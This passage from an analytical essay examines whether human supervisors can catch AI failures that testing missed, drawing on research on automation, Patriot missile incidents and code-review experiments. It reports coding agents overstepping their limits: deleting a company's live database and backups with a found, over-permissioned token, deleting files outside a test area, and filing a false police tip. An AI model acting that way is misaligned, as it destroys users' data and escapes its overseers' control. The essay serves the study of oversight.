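# Whether human supervisors can recover from AI failures that testing did not anticipate

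## The assumption that a human will catch what testing missed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people, called supervisors, to watch an AI system while it works and to correct it, stop it or take over from it when it goes wrong. Developers test a system before they release it, but they can only write tests for situations that somebody thought of, and the system meets others in use. Many organisations count on supervisors to deal with whatever the tests missed, and the premise that they will manage this is the recovery assumption. It is older than modern AI. Psychologists were already arguing over it in the early 1980s in connection with automated process plants and aircraft.

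The assumption now also covers AI agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools and acting on files, accounts or machines. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day.

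The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, assuming without checking that this would affect only staging. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. The agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine, and the token had the broadest permissions Railway grants. A deletion made through Railway's web dashboard can be undone within 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, which at the time deleted volumes immediately, with no undo. The volume-level backups were deleted too, and it all took nine seconds.

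Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that sets out what the model can do and how it behaved under testing, describes a wide range of safety evaluations, including some of the model's conduct as an agent. Similar behavior to this failure had already appeared in testing, where The American Bazaar reported that the model had found and used authentication tokens belonging to other users. But a model developer could not easily have listed in advance the particular combination of a stray token with excessive permissions on a customer's laptop and a cloud service with no undo.

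Cursor's own written rules and the project's were also meant to restrain the agent, but Crane said that both failed, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Crane was following the agent's actions in real time, according to Adevărul's *Confesiunea unui agent AI, după ce a șters toată baza de date*, which relays The Guardian, but this did not prevent the deletion. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* describes how some rental companies could not find the records of people who had come to pick up a car. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion by either route.

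Makers of coding agents are fairly open about expecting users to catch such failures. In the security documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the company tells users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." In manual mode, users do this through approval prompts that the agent shows before it takes an action. Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews most actions in the user's place.

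### The argument in six premises

A failure mode is one distinct way a system can go wrong, and it is unanticipated if the testers wrote no test for it and the supervisors have no prepared response. Recovery means noticing a failure, understanding it and acting in time to prevent or limit the harm. This depends on the supervisors and on their displays, alarms, authority, staffing, training and means of intervening, so it makes sense to judge the whole oversight arrangement. As far as Crane's story shows, PocketOS's arrangement was one founder reading along, with no confirmation step between the agent's command and the loss of the data.

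With these terms, the reasoning behind the recovery assumption comes out as follows.

1. Testing leaves some failure modes unfound.
2. A supervisor will be watching when one of them occurs.
3. The failure will show in something the supervisor sees.
4. The supervisor will recognise it as a failure and understand it.
5. The supervisor will have the time, the authority and the means to act.
6. Acting will limit the harm.

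Therefore the untested remainder is an acceptable risk.

People seldom write this argument out in full, which is part of the trouble with it. Premise 1 is a concession, and the other five are meant to make up for it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) explains that an engineer can do without those five, and rely on automatic limits alone, if the designers have formalised every relevant system and every scenario in which the limits must hold, as they do for a fuel injector pump. Nobody can do that for an agent with access to a company's files and accounts, so designers put a person in the loop to cover what they could not define.

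In the PocketOS deletion, premise 2 and perhaps premise 3 held, but premise 5 failed. Other incidents fail on different premises. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an automated test when it filed a false tip about an unsolved homicide on a Philadelphia police website. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on September 28. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the tip had ended up as spam and that the police did not know about it until the company told them in October. For 72 days, nobody knew there was anything to act on. This was a silent failure, one that produces no alarm, error message or visibly wrong result. An undo window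 like the one Railway has since added would probably have rescued PocketOS within minutes, but it would not have helped in Philadelphia.

A third case, if it happened as told, tests premise 4. A developer wrote on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, so the evidence is thin, and TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* treats it as an allegation. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was rebuilding a test environment and followed Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, out of the test area and into the live files. Anyone reading along would presumably have seen the agent clearing a test folder, which was roughly what it was supposed to do.

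Even if all six premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion, because "acceptable" depends on how often untested failures happen and how bad they are. Suppose these failures occur at a rate *f*, each does harm *h* when nobody steps in, and supervisors fully recover from a share *r* of them. The expected harm is then *f* × *h* × (1 − *r*), and supervisors remove *f* × *h* × *r*. The amount removed is the recovery credit, the reduction in estimated risk that assessors grant because they expect a human to recover. When *f* × *h* is tiny, as with a spelling assistant, *r* hardly matters and no supervisor is needed. The recovery assumption matters only where an unattended failure would be serious, and there whether the risk is acceptable depends mostly on *r*.

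### Why the premises multiply

It is tempting to estimate *r* by asking how good supervisors are on the whole. But recovery is a chain, and it fails if any link does. Suppose that somebody is certainly watching, so that premise 2 costs nothing. Four steps remain: the failure shows, the supervisor understands it, the supervisor is able to act, and the action works. Give each step an 80% chance of success, given that the step before it succeeded:

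0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

If recovery takes four steps that each succeed 80% of the time, it happens in about 41% of cases. If somebody is watching only 80% of the time, the recovery rate drops to about 33%. The 80% figure is illustrative, but the same pattern holds for other values. An assessor who assigns a recovery credit of 80% because each of the four steps looks 80% reliable expects a fifth of the harm to remain. The actual share is 59%, almost three times as much. Recovering from 90% of failures would require each of four equally reliable steps to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

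The product also cannot exceed its smallest factor. If a supervisor has a 5% chance of stepping in within nine seconds, better displays, better training and a more attentive person cannot raise the chance of recovery above 5%, so money spent improving the steps that are already reliable has almost no effect.

The phrase "given that the step before it succeeded" matters because researchers usually study the steps separately, with one experiment on noticing and another on taking over, and separate success rates can't simply be multiplied. If the only thing known is that each of the four steps succeeds in 80% of failures overall, the share in which all four succeed could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if every step goes wrong in the same failures, and 20% if each step goes wrong in different ones. Finding the actual share requires measuring the whole chain, from the failure to the limiting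 of harm.

Many failures unfold slowly and give the supervisor, or a second supervisor, another chance to recover. If each attempt has a 41% chance of success and the attempts are independent, two would succeed at least once in about 65% of cases, and three in about 79%. But the attempts are not independent when the display does not show the failure, because a second look at the display will miss it too, and so will a second supervisor. Repetition helps when a supervisor's attention lapses, but it does little when the signal or the stop button is missing.

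### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of these worries predate AI agents by decades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on automated process plants with examples from the flight deck, describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to get rid of them. The designer automates the tasks he or she can specify and leaves the operator with those that "the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, as premises 2 to 6 describe.

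Automation makes these duties harder. Skills fade without use, so an expert operator who spends years watching may lose that expertise. Operators are usually called to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which demands more skill than usual. The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether it is working properly, often with no way to check its decisions as fast as it makes them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Simulators are only a partial remedy. Trainers can use them to teach general problem-solving strategies and give practice with rare events, but "unknown faults cannot be simulated." The most reliable systems may therefore need the largest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

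Bainbridge relied on earlier studies and examples, not a new experiment, and wrote about trained control-room operators. A founder supervising a coding agent probably has less training but more recent practice at the task itself. The core of the argument still applies. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it by arguing that people who supervise automation without skill in the task would not know what they were looking at and would be no use if they had to take over.

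Bainbridge wanted to keep the human operator, supported by alarms, regular hands-on practice and automatic systems that fail obviously. But for failures that run their course within a few seconds, Bainbridge argued that the response must itself be automatic and reliable, and that the process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Designers of AI agents have reason to remember this limit.

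### What a supervisor needs

More recent authors have proposed conditions that would make oversight work. Sarah Sterz, Markus Langer and colleagues published a set in 2024, and *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a seminar report, lists four. The supervisor needs access to the relevant facts about the situation ("epistemic access"), the power to change the system's behavior and its effects ("causal power"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

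Access to the facts corresponds to premises 3 and 4, and causal power to premises 5 and 6. The six-premise argument has a gap because no premise covers self-control or fitting intentions. Premise 2 assumes that the supervisor is watching, but what the supervisor wants also matters a good deal. Someone using a coding agent mainly wants the code finished, and every approval prompt delays that. Sterz and Langer also claim that a supervisor is effective if and only if he or she is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. If they are right, a well-meaning supervisor who lacks the facts or the power is not morally responsible when the system fails, even if the job description assigns that responsibility.

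*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so, which creates an illusion of control. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate arrangement in which named people have training for the role and a place for it in the organisation. It defines the effectiveness of oversight as how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Much of what is called human oversight of coding agents falls short of that standard because it amounts to a person being present.

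Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational, takes place before or during a system's use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and mostly concerns detection, repair and incentives. They allow for "active oversight", in which a person watches live and may step in, but they insist that oversight prevents harm only when combined with some means of control. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" for both monitoring and intervening. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but the distinction is useful because the recovery assumption requires both oversight and control. An engineer's review of a log the next morning may be excellent oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense, and it will help to fix the system, but it comes too late to satisfy premise 5.

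Manheim and Homewood argue that active oversight is possible only if the supervisor understands the system and its outputs and can intervene before the damage is done. They doubt that live review of code changes written by language models meets this test, because even the developers of a complex program often do not understand what a change to it will do. If they are right, premise 4 fails for a large share of what coding agents do, even when the supervisor has enough time to act. They do not conclude that a human in the loop is always useless, but they ask for a substantive argument, specific to the system, that the oversight works as its designers claim. Such an argument is hard to avoid under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The natural place to make it is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe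 enough for a stated use.

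## What makes a failure unanticipated, and to whom

An unanticipated failure is one that no test or prepared response covers. It need not be rare, silent or unfamiliar, though people often confuse these properties.

A failure can be rare, silent or unfamiliar and still have been anticipated. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never meet in service. Conversely, a routine problem can lead to an unanticipated failure. Mismatched credentials are common in software work, but at PocketOS a mismatch led to a deletion that nobody had prepared for. Chatbot makers warn users that their systems make mistakes, so an invented reference is an anticipated failure even though no alarm alerts the supervisor to it. A new operator finds most alarms unfamiliar, but somebody anticipated every alarm that has a page in the procedures.

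A weakness of this definition is that the answer depends on how broadly one describes the failure. That an agent might destroy data it should not touch was an obvious worry long before the PocketOS failure, but probably nobody had foreseen an agent finding a stray token whose permissions also reached the backups. A workable rule is to describe the failure at the level of detail where a test would have exposed it or a response would have worked. By that rule, a firm with off-site backups and a rehearsed restore had anticipated the PocketOS failure, even if it knew none of the details. A stop button counts as a prepared response only if the supervisors also know when to press it.

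### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The harder question is who has to anticipate the failure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army's Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an insider's account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

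In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to fight a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in a more cluttered sky, where the software is much more likely to misidentify objects. Studies before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and under the first guidance, units were not to use it.

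In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army was very pleased with the result. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, and later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble, and a technical specialist on the Army's 2003 investigation later told him that it had predicted everything. Meanwhile, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training and taught them to trust the system. Its own board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking.

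When the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, it made a sort of mistake that the testers had seen before but the crew had little preparation for. By the strict definition, the failure was anticipated, although for the crew it might as well not have been. It seems better to keep the strict definition and to ask, for each failure, who had foreseen it and whom they had told. Failures that testers know about and supervisors don't are the easiest to fix, since the remedy starts with telling the supervisors.

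The F-18 shootdown comes closer to being unanticipated. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody had taken a second look. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only for them to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that, because the batteries were in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready would make it fire. A missile launched, and its seeker found the F-18. The standby routine made this failure possible, and since commanders had adopted it only after the first shootdown, probably nobody had tested it in combination with automatic mode.

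The board wanted the director reprimanded for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024), which takes the 2003 shootdowns as one of its four cases, traces the trouble to earlier choices about software by senior procurement officials and defence contractors. Hawley would partly agree, since he also complains that the Army evaluates its systems so late in development that little can still change. But he puts more weight on what the Army did with a system whose faults it had good reason to know, and in both accounts the person at the console was the last to learn of the problem.

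### The quarrel over "automation failure"

Experiments could test whether supervisors can recover from failures like these, but most have tested other kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study how operators handle automation in nuclear plants, made this criticism in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which appeared with fifteen commentaries. They argued that researchers define automation failure either so narrowly that the definition excludes real accidents or so broadly that it explains little. To elementary failure, in which an automatic function breaks or is lost, they added systemic failure, in which the automation works as designed but on bad input or in conditions outside its design, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Checking whether the automation is broken won't reveal a systemic failure. The false missile track that led to the loss of the F-18 looks like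 another example.

Kanaan and Donmez, two of the commentators, checked the complaint against 164 studies of automated driving. According to Skraaning and Jamieson's rejoinder to the commentaries, 82 of the 93 classifiable failure events involved the automation entering hidden or unexpected modes, and only two studies used systemic failures. Skraaning and Jamieson had suspected that nearly everyone staged a sudden, unexplained loss of function. They were wrong on that detail, but the review confirmed that the range of failures studied is narrow. Another commentator conceded that most experiments, including his own, give participants a fixed number of randomly timed failures, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. Operators in the field also learn when it tends to fail. Laboratory results may therefore understate how well experienced people handle failures they have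 come to expect, and they provide almost no evidence about systemic ones.

The other replies mostly concerned where to draw the boundary. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* endorsed the systemic category but called for studying how the whole system of people and machines responds, since a lone operator facing a single automatic function is unusual. It also described an experiment on teams flying a simulated reconnaissance drone. When part of a display failed, the human members worked around it by passing each other the missing information. But when a teammate they believed was an AI failed (it was actually a confederate of the experimenters), they badgered it to do as they asked, and many teams gave up on the target. Some participants decided that they must be at fault, since the AI ought to know the task better than they did. If that reaction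 is common, an AI agent's failure may be harder to recognise than the same error on a gauge.

*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) argues that a failure is a departure from someone's expectations, and that it is unclear whose should count. If software does what its designers specified and people die, observers can call this a failure of the automation or a failure of the organisation to test for the situation, and the label influences who is blamed. Chiou doubted that the field needs an agreed classification, but thought that a catalogue of failures with overlapping labels would help people who test systems in use. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) recommends that researchers specify what the interface must tell the crew, including when the automation performs as designed, instead of classifying failures. Skraaning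 and Jamieson considered this too reactive because designers would be correcting displays one accident at a time.

*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) largely settles what should count as a failure when judging recovery. It notes that operators care about what the automation does for them, and see any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as a failure, whatever its cause. The harm is also the same whatever the cause. More worrying, none of the fifteen commentaries in the exchange argued that the failures experimenters currently use are representative. Much of the evidence on how people cope with failure thus comes from failures that were convenient to stage.

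### Why testers cannot list every failure

A longer list of test scenarios would still miss some failures in open settings. Van Paassen and colleagues borrow a distinction between closed and open systems. A lift is fairly closed, since it runs in an empty shaft and opens its doors at a fixed number of floors, so engineers can define and measure nearly everything it will meet. Street traffic is open, and designers of automation for open settings have to work from the scenarios they imagine. These leave things out even when the designers foresee the main event. On one airliner, designers had fitted a device to open the cockpit door if cabin pressure failed, but when the pressure did fail, the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

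AI agents sit far towards the open end. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that agents are designed to work across different uses without step-by-step instructions, which makes it impossible to list every sequence of actions they might take. An agent with only 20 possible actions at each of 10 steps could follow about 10 trillion sequences, and checking one every second would take more than 300,000 years. Real agents have more options than that, and the same sequence can be right in one customer's account and do serious damage in another's, depending on what is stored there. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing behaviour over many steps costs far more than testing single answers, and that most firms deploying agents cannot afford reliable coverage. They conclude that people must judge an agent's actions while it runs.

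### Shared blind spots

Testers have to sample, and they tend to sample failures they can imagine. Developers fix the failures that testers find, so the ones that remain are mostly hard to think of. The most serious objection to relying on supervisors for these is that supervisors may find the same failures hard to think of. If they do, the remaining failures will be much harder for them than failures in general, and their record on those will be a poor guide to how they will do.

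Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose there are 100 equally likely failure modes, 50 easy and 50 hard. Testers find 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and developers fix whatever the testers find. Supervisors catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Failure modes | Left after testing | Of those, caught by supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 5 | 4 |
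| Hard | 50 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 12 |

Supervisors catch 50% of all 100 failure modes, but only 12 of the 45 that remain after testing, or about 27%. An assessor who measured 50% on a representative set of failures and granted that much recovery credit would expect 22 or 23 failure modes to get past both testing and supervisors, but 33 do.

Better testing can make supervisors look worse. If testers found only half of the easy failures, supervisors would catch about 43% of the remainder. If testers found all of them, the supervisors' rate would drop to 20%. The extra testing is still worth doing because fewer failures get through in total, but the improvement comes from the testers, and supervisors deserve less credit.

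The general formula comes from work on backup software. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions to the same specification, expecting them to fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that using separate teams does not guarantee independence. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, and the next version is more likely to fail on it too. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. The chance that two versions both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs. Because a variance is never negative, this chance is at least as high as independence would predict.

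Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. What is hard for one team may then be easy for another, and a covariance takes the place of the variance. For testers and supervisors, let *t* be the chance that testers miss a given failure mode and *s* the chance that supervisors miss it. Then, across all failure modes,

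chance that both miss = average *t* × average *s* + covariance of *t* and *s*

In the illustration, the average miss rates are 0.45 and 0.50, and their product is 0.225. Adding the covariance of 0.105 gives 0.33, which corresponds to the 33 failure modes that get past everyone. The formula assumes that, for any one failure mode, the supervisors' chance of missing it does not depend on whether the testers missed it. This assumption is generous, because supervisors who relax because a system has passed its tests will do worse than the formula predicts.

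There is good evidence that people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written programs each ran a million test cases. Programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Taking a majority vote among three of them still cut the failure rate tenfold on average, so the extra programs helped, though less than independent failures would predict.

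The Patriot case suggests why supervisors might share the testers' blind spots. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occur in operational tests, particularly when events go off-script and crews meet something they have not trained for. Such training draws on failures already recorded, so it improves supervisors most where the testers were already strong, which makes the covariance positive.

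But the covariance need not be positive, and one experiment close to the situation of testers and supervisors found little sign that it was. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to two ways of finding faults in one program. It used data from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs, 27 by reading the code and 36 by running tests. In one program the covariance was +0.004, practically zero. In the other it was −0.038, which meant the two methods together would leave about 18% of faults unfound, compared with the 22% or so predicted by independence. Code readers missed 70% of one class of fault, involving the labels for train routes, while testers missed 29%, but the readers did better on the remaining faults. The study was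 small, and the experimenters had chosen only faults that either method could in principle detect. Excluding faults that neither method can find makes the combination look better than it is, because those faults raise the covariance.

The shared-blind-spot argument therefore fails when supervisors know or see something the testers did not. If the supervisors in the illustration instead caught 20% of the easy failures and 80% of the hard ones, their average would still be 50%, but they would catch 33 of the 45 failures left after testing, or 73%. An operator who knows which friendly aircraft are due overhead has this kind of information, as does a database administrator who knows which volume holds the live bookings. A developer who supervises a coding agent by reading the same logs as its testers, with the same idea of what a mistake looks like, mostly does not.

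The argument also weakens when developers don't fix the failures that testers find. If developers in the illustration repaired only half of the failures found, many easy ones would remain, and the supervisors' catch rate would rise back to about 43%, though more failures would get through overall. That figure holds only if supervisors can handle the easy failures without help, and the Patriot crews had little training to deal with the known failures left in their system.

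## Noticing a failure that raises no alarm

A supervisor can know more about a system than its testers did and still miss a failure because nothing prompted a check. Checking then depends entirely on the supervisor's own initiative, and psychologists have several reasons to expect that initiative to fade when a system usually works. Attention declines over a long watch. People check a machine less when it has been steadily reliable, which psychologists call complacency. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestions instead of looking for their own evidence, which is called automation bias. And people are more likely to miss things that are rare.

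### Steady automation and busy people

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people do four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

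After about 20 minutes, the participants with a constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its misses than those whose routine kept changing. Supervisors have a reason to keep checking a machine that varies. Some of the constant routines were poor throughout, so steadiness seems to have mattered at least as much as quality.

When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very well, however reliable the routine was. When they also had to manage steering and fuel, they gave their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it, which is sensible as long as the routine works.

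Those participants had many malfunctions to practise on, but a real supervisor may meet only one. Molloy and Parasuraman tested that case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). People doing a complex monitoring task were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early.

People usually hand a job to a coding agent so they can do something else. This puts them in the position of the busy participants, with an agent that is right most of the time and no gauge to watch.

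### When the thing to find almost never happens

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are rarely there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, simulated this by having people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They also took less time to decide that an image contained no tool when tools were rarer.

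People supervising AI may encounter failures much less than 1% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes psychologist Stephen Mitroff's study of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players presumably knew the very rare items less well because they had seen them less often, but the same would be true of supervisors and an AI system's rare failures.

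Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 young adults search for tools among pictures of everyday objects, and let half of them reverse their previous answer by pressing another key. As the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 2%, misses rose from 10% to 31% without that key, but only from 4% to 10% with it, an increase that was not statistically significant. If the same thing happens with approval prompts, some users realise what they have approved just after approving it, which helps only if the action can still be undone.

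Slips of the finger probably don't fully explain the misses. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings showed no reliable change. The average shift toward reluctance was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large but probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts.

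The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Users of a coding agent learn something similar each time they approve a command and see nothing go wrong. Silent failures make this worse, because users get the same reassurance after approving something harmful.

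*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed. Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not help, and neither did showing the display one half at a time. A forced delay before answering did not get rid of the effect. One team did eliminate it by asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. But the effect came back when another team then asked whether the chosen item really was a target.

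Becker and colleagues had more success with practice targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays that contained a known T, each followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the real ones. The students then searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit went mostly to whichever letter the extra displays had featured more. Eye tracking suggested that practice had drawn their gaze towards that letter's features without making them inspect more of the display. This remedy should therefore help least with unanticipated failures, because designers can't model practice targets on them.

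Letters and photographs differ greatly from the work of an AI agent, whose mistakes may lie in what a line of code means rather than how it looks. To test whether people notice such mistakes, experimenters have to plant defects in code and see who finds them.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Another reviewed little of what an agent did "unless it is not working", so silent failures would get little attention.

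The main experiment had 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. Before handing in a function, they had to run a set of automatic checks on it, and it had to pass. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that a function met every requirement.

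In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a defect that passed the checks (a silent defect), and one that failed the checks, with a comment alongside them pointing out the problem (a visible failure). The order varied between participants, who saw how their first three functions had done before starting the second round.

Participants readily identified the visible failures. They fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and in 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. (One participant's final task had no usable data.)

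One of the tasks shows why the silent defects were hard to find. The function had to add up what each member of a gym-like business owed, counting approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. If a member has an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25, the defective code gives the correct total of $40, so this sensible test doesn't reveal the defect. If a member has a charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the correct total is zero, but the defective code gives $40.

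A test can reveal a bug only if the right code and the wrong code give different answers on it. To choose such a test on purpose, a supervisor needs some idea of what might be wrong, which would be harder to form if they shared a blind spot with the testers. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, usually reveals nothing.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

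| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 | |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Two more defects were fixed outside this sequence, for a total of 28. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness is a poor explanation for the 43 misses. In 34 of those misses, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants who did produce such evidence usually fixed the defect, but in five misses they did not see what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

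Some of this looks like automation bias. Despite the instructions, one participant assumed that the code was correct because it had passed the compulsory checks. Another copied the requirements to the agent and asked it to handle the edge cases. Asking an agent to test its own code can help, but a user who doesn't know what the tests covered has only a second opinion from the same source. In Cooke's drone experiment, some people decided that they must be at fault because the AI ought to know better. People who think this way would find it hard to question that second opinion.

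Participants had little sense of when they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a success, and it barely changed in the second round, even though they had seen their first results. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught.

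Measuring activity would not be a reliable way for an employer to judge oversight either. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, but typing and mouse movement did not distinguish the two. People who fixed the defect spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart measurements were not a reliable guide. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

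The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more watchful. When a silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. If this is right, a single success is enough to restore the old habits. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and even with 11 different people, 1 in 11 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive, not conclusive.

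The improvement in the second round is easier to believe, though not easy to interpret. Participants were no more likely to check than before, but they recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 tasks where they had revealing evidence, up from 11 of 15 in the first round. One explained that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful, but supervisors at work are seldom told after three tasks which ones they got wrong.

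These rates may not carry over to real work. Detection depended on the defect, from 9 of 12 for the billing function down to 1 of 12 for a function that merged overlapping bookings of a room. There the agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class ending at ten and another starting at ten became a single booking. With only six defects, all chosen by the experimenters, the overall 39% mostly reflects their choice of defects. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted making less effort for that reason. On the other hand, the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks. If the research on rare targets is any guide, people whose agent is wrong once in several hundred tasks would notice a smaller share of its errors than these participants did.

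### Ninety-seven percent approved

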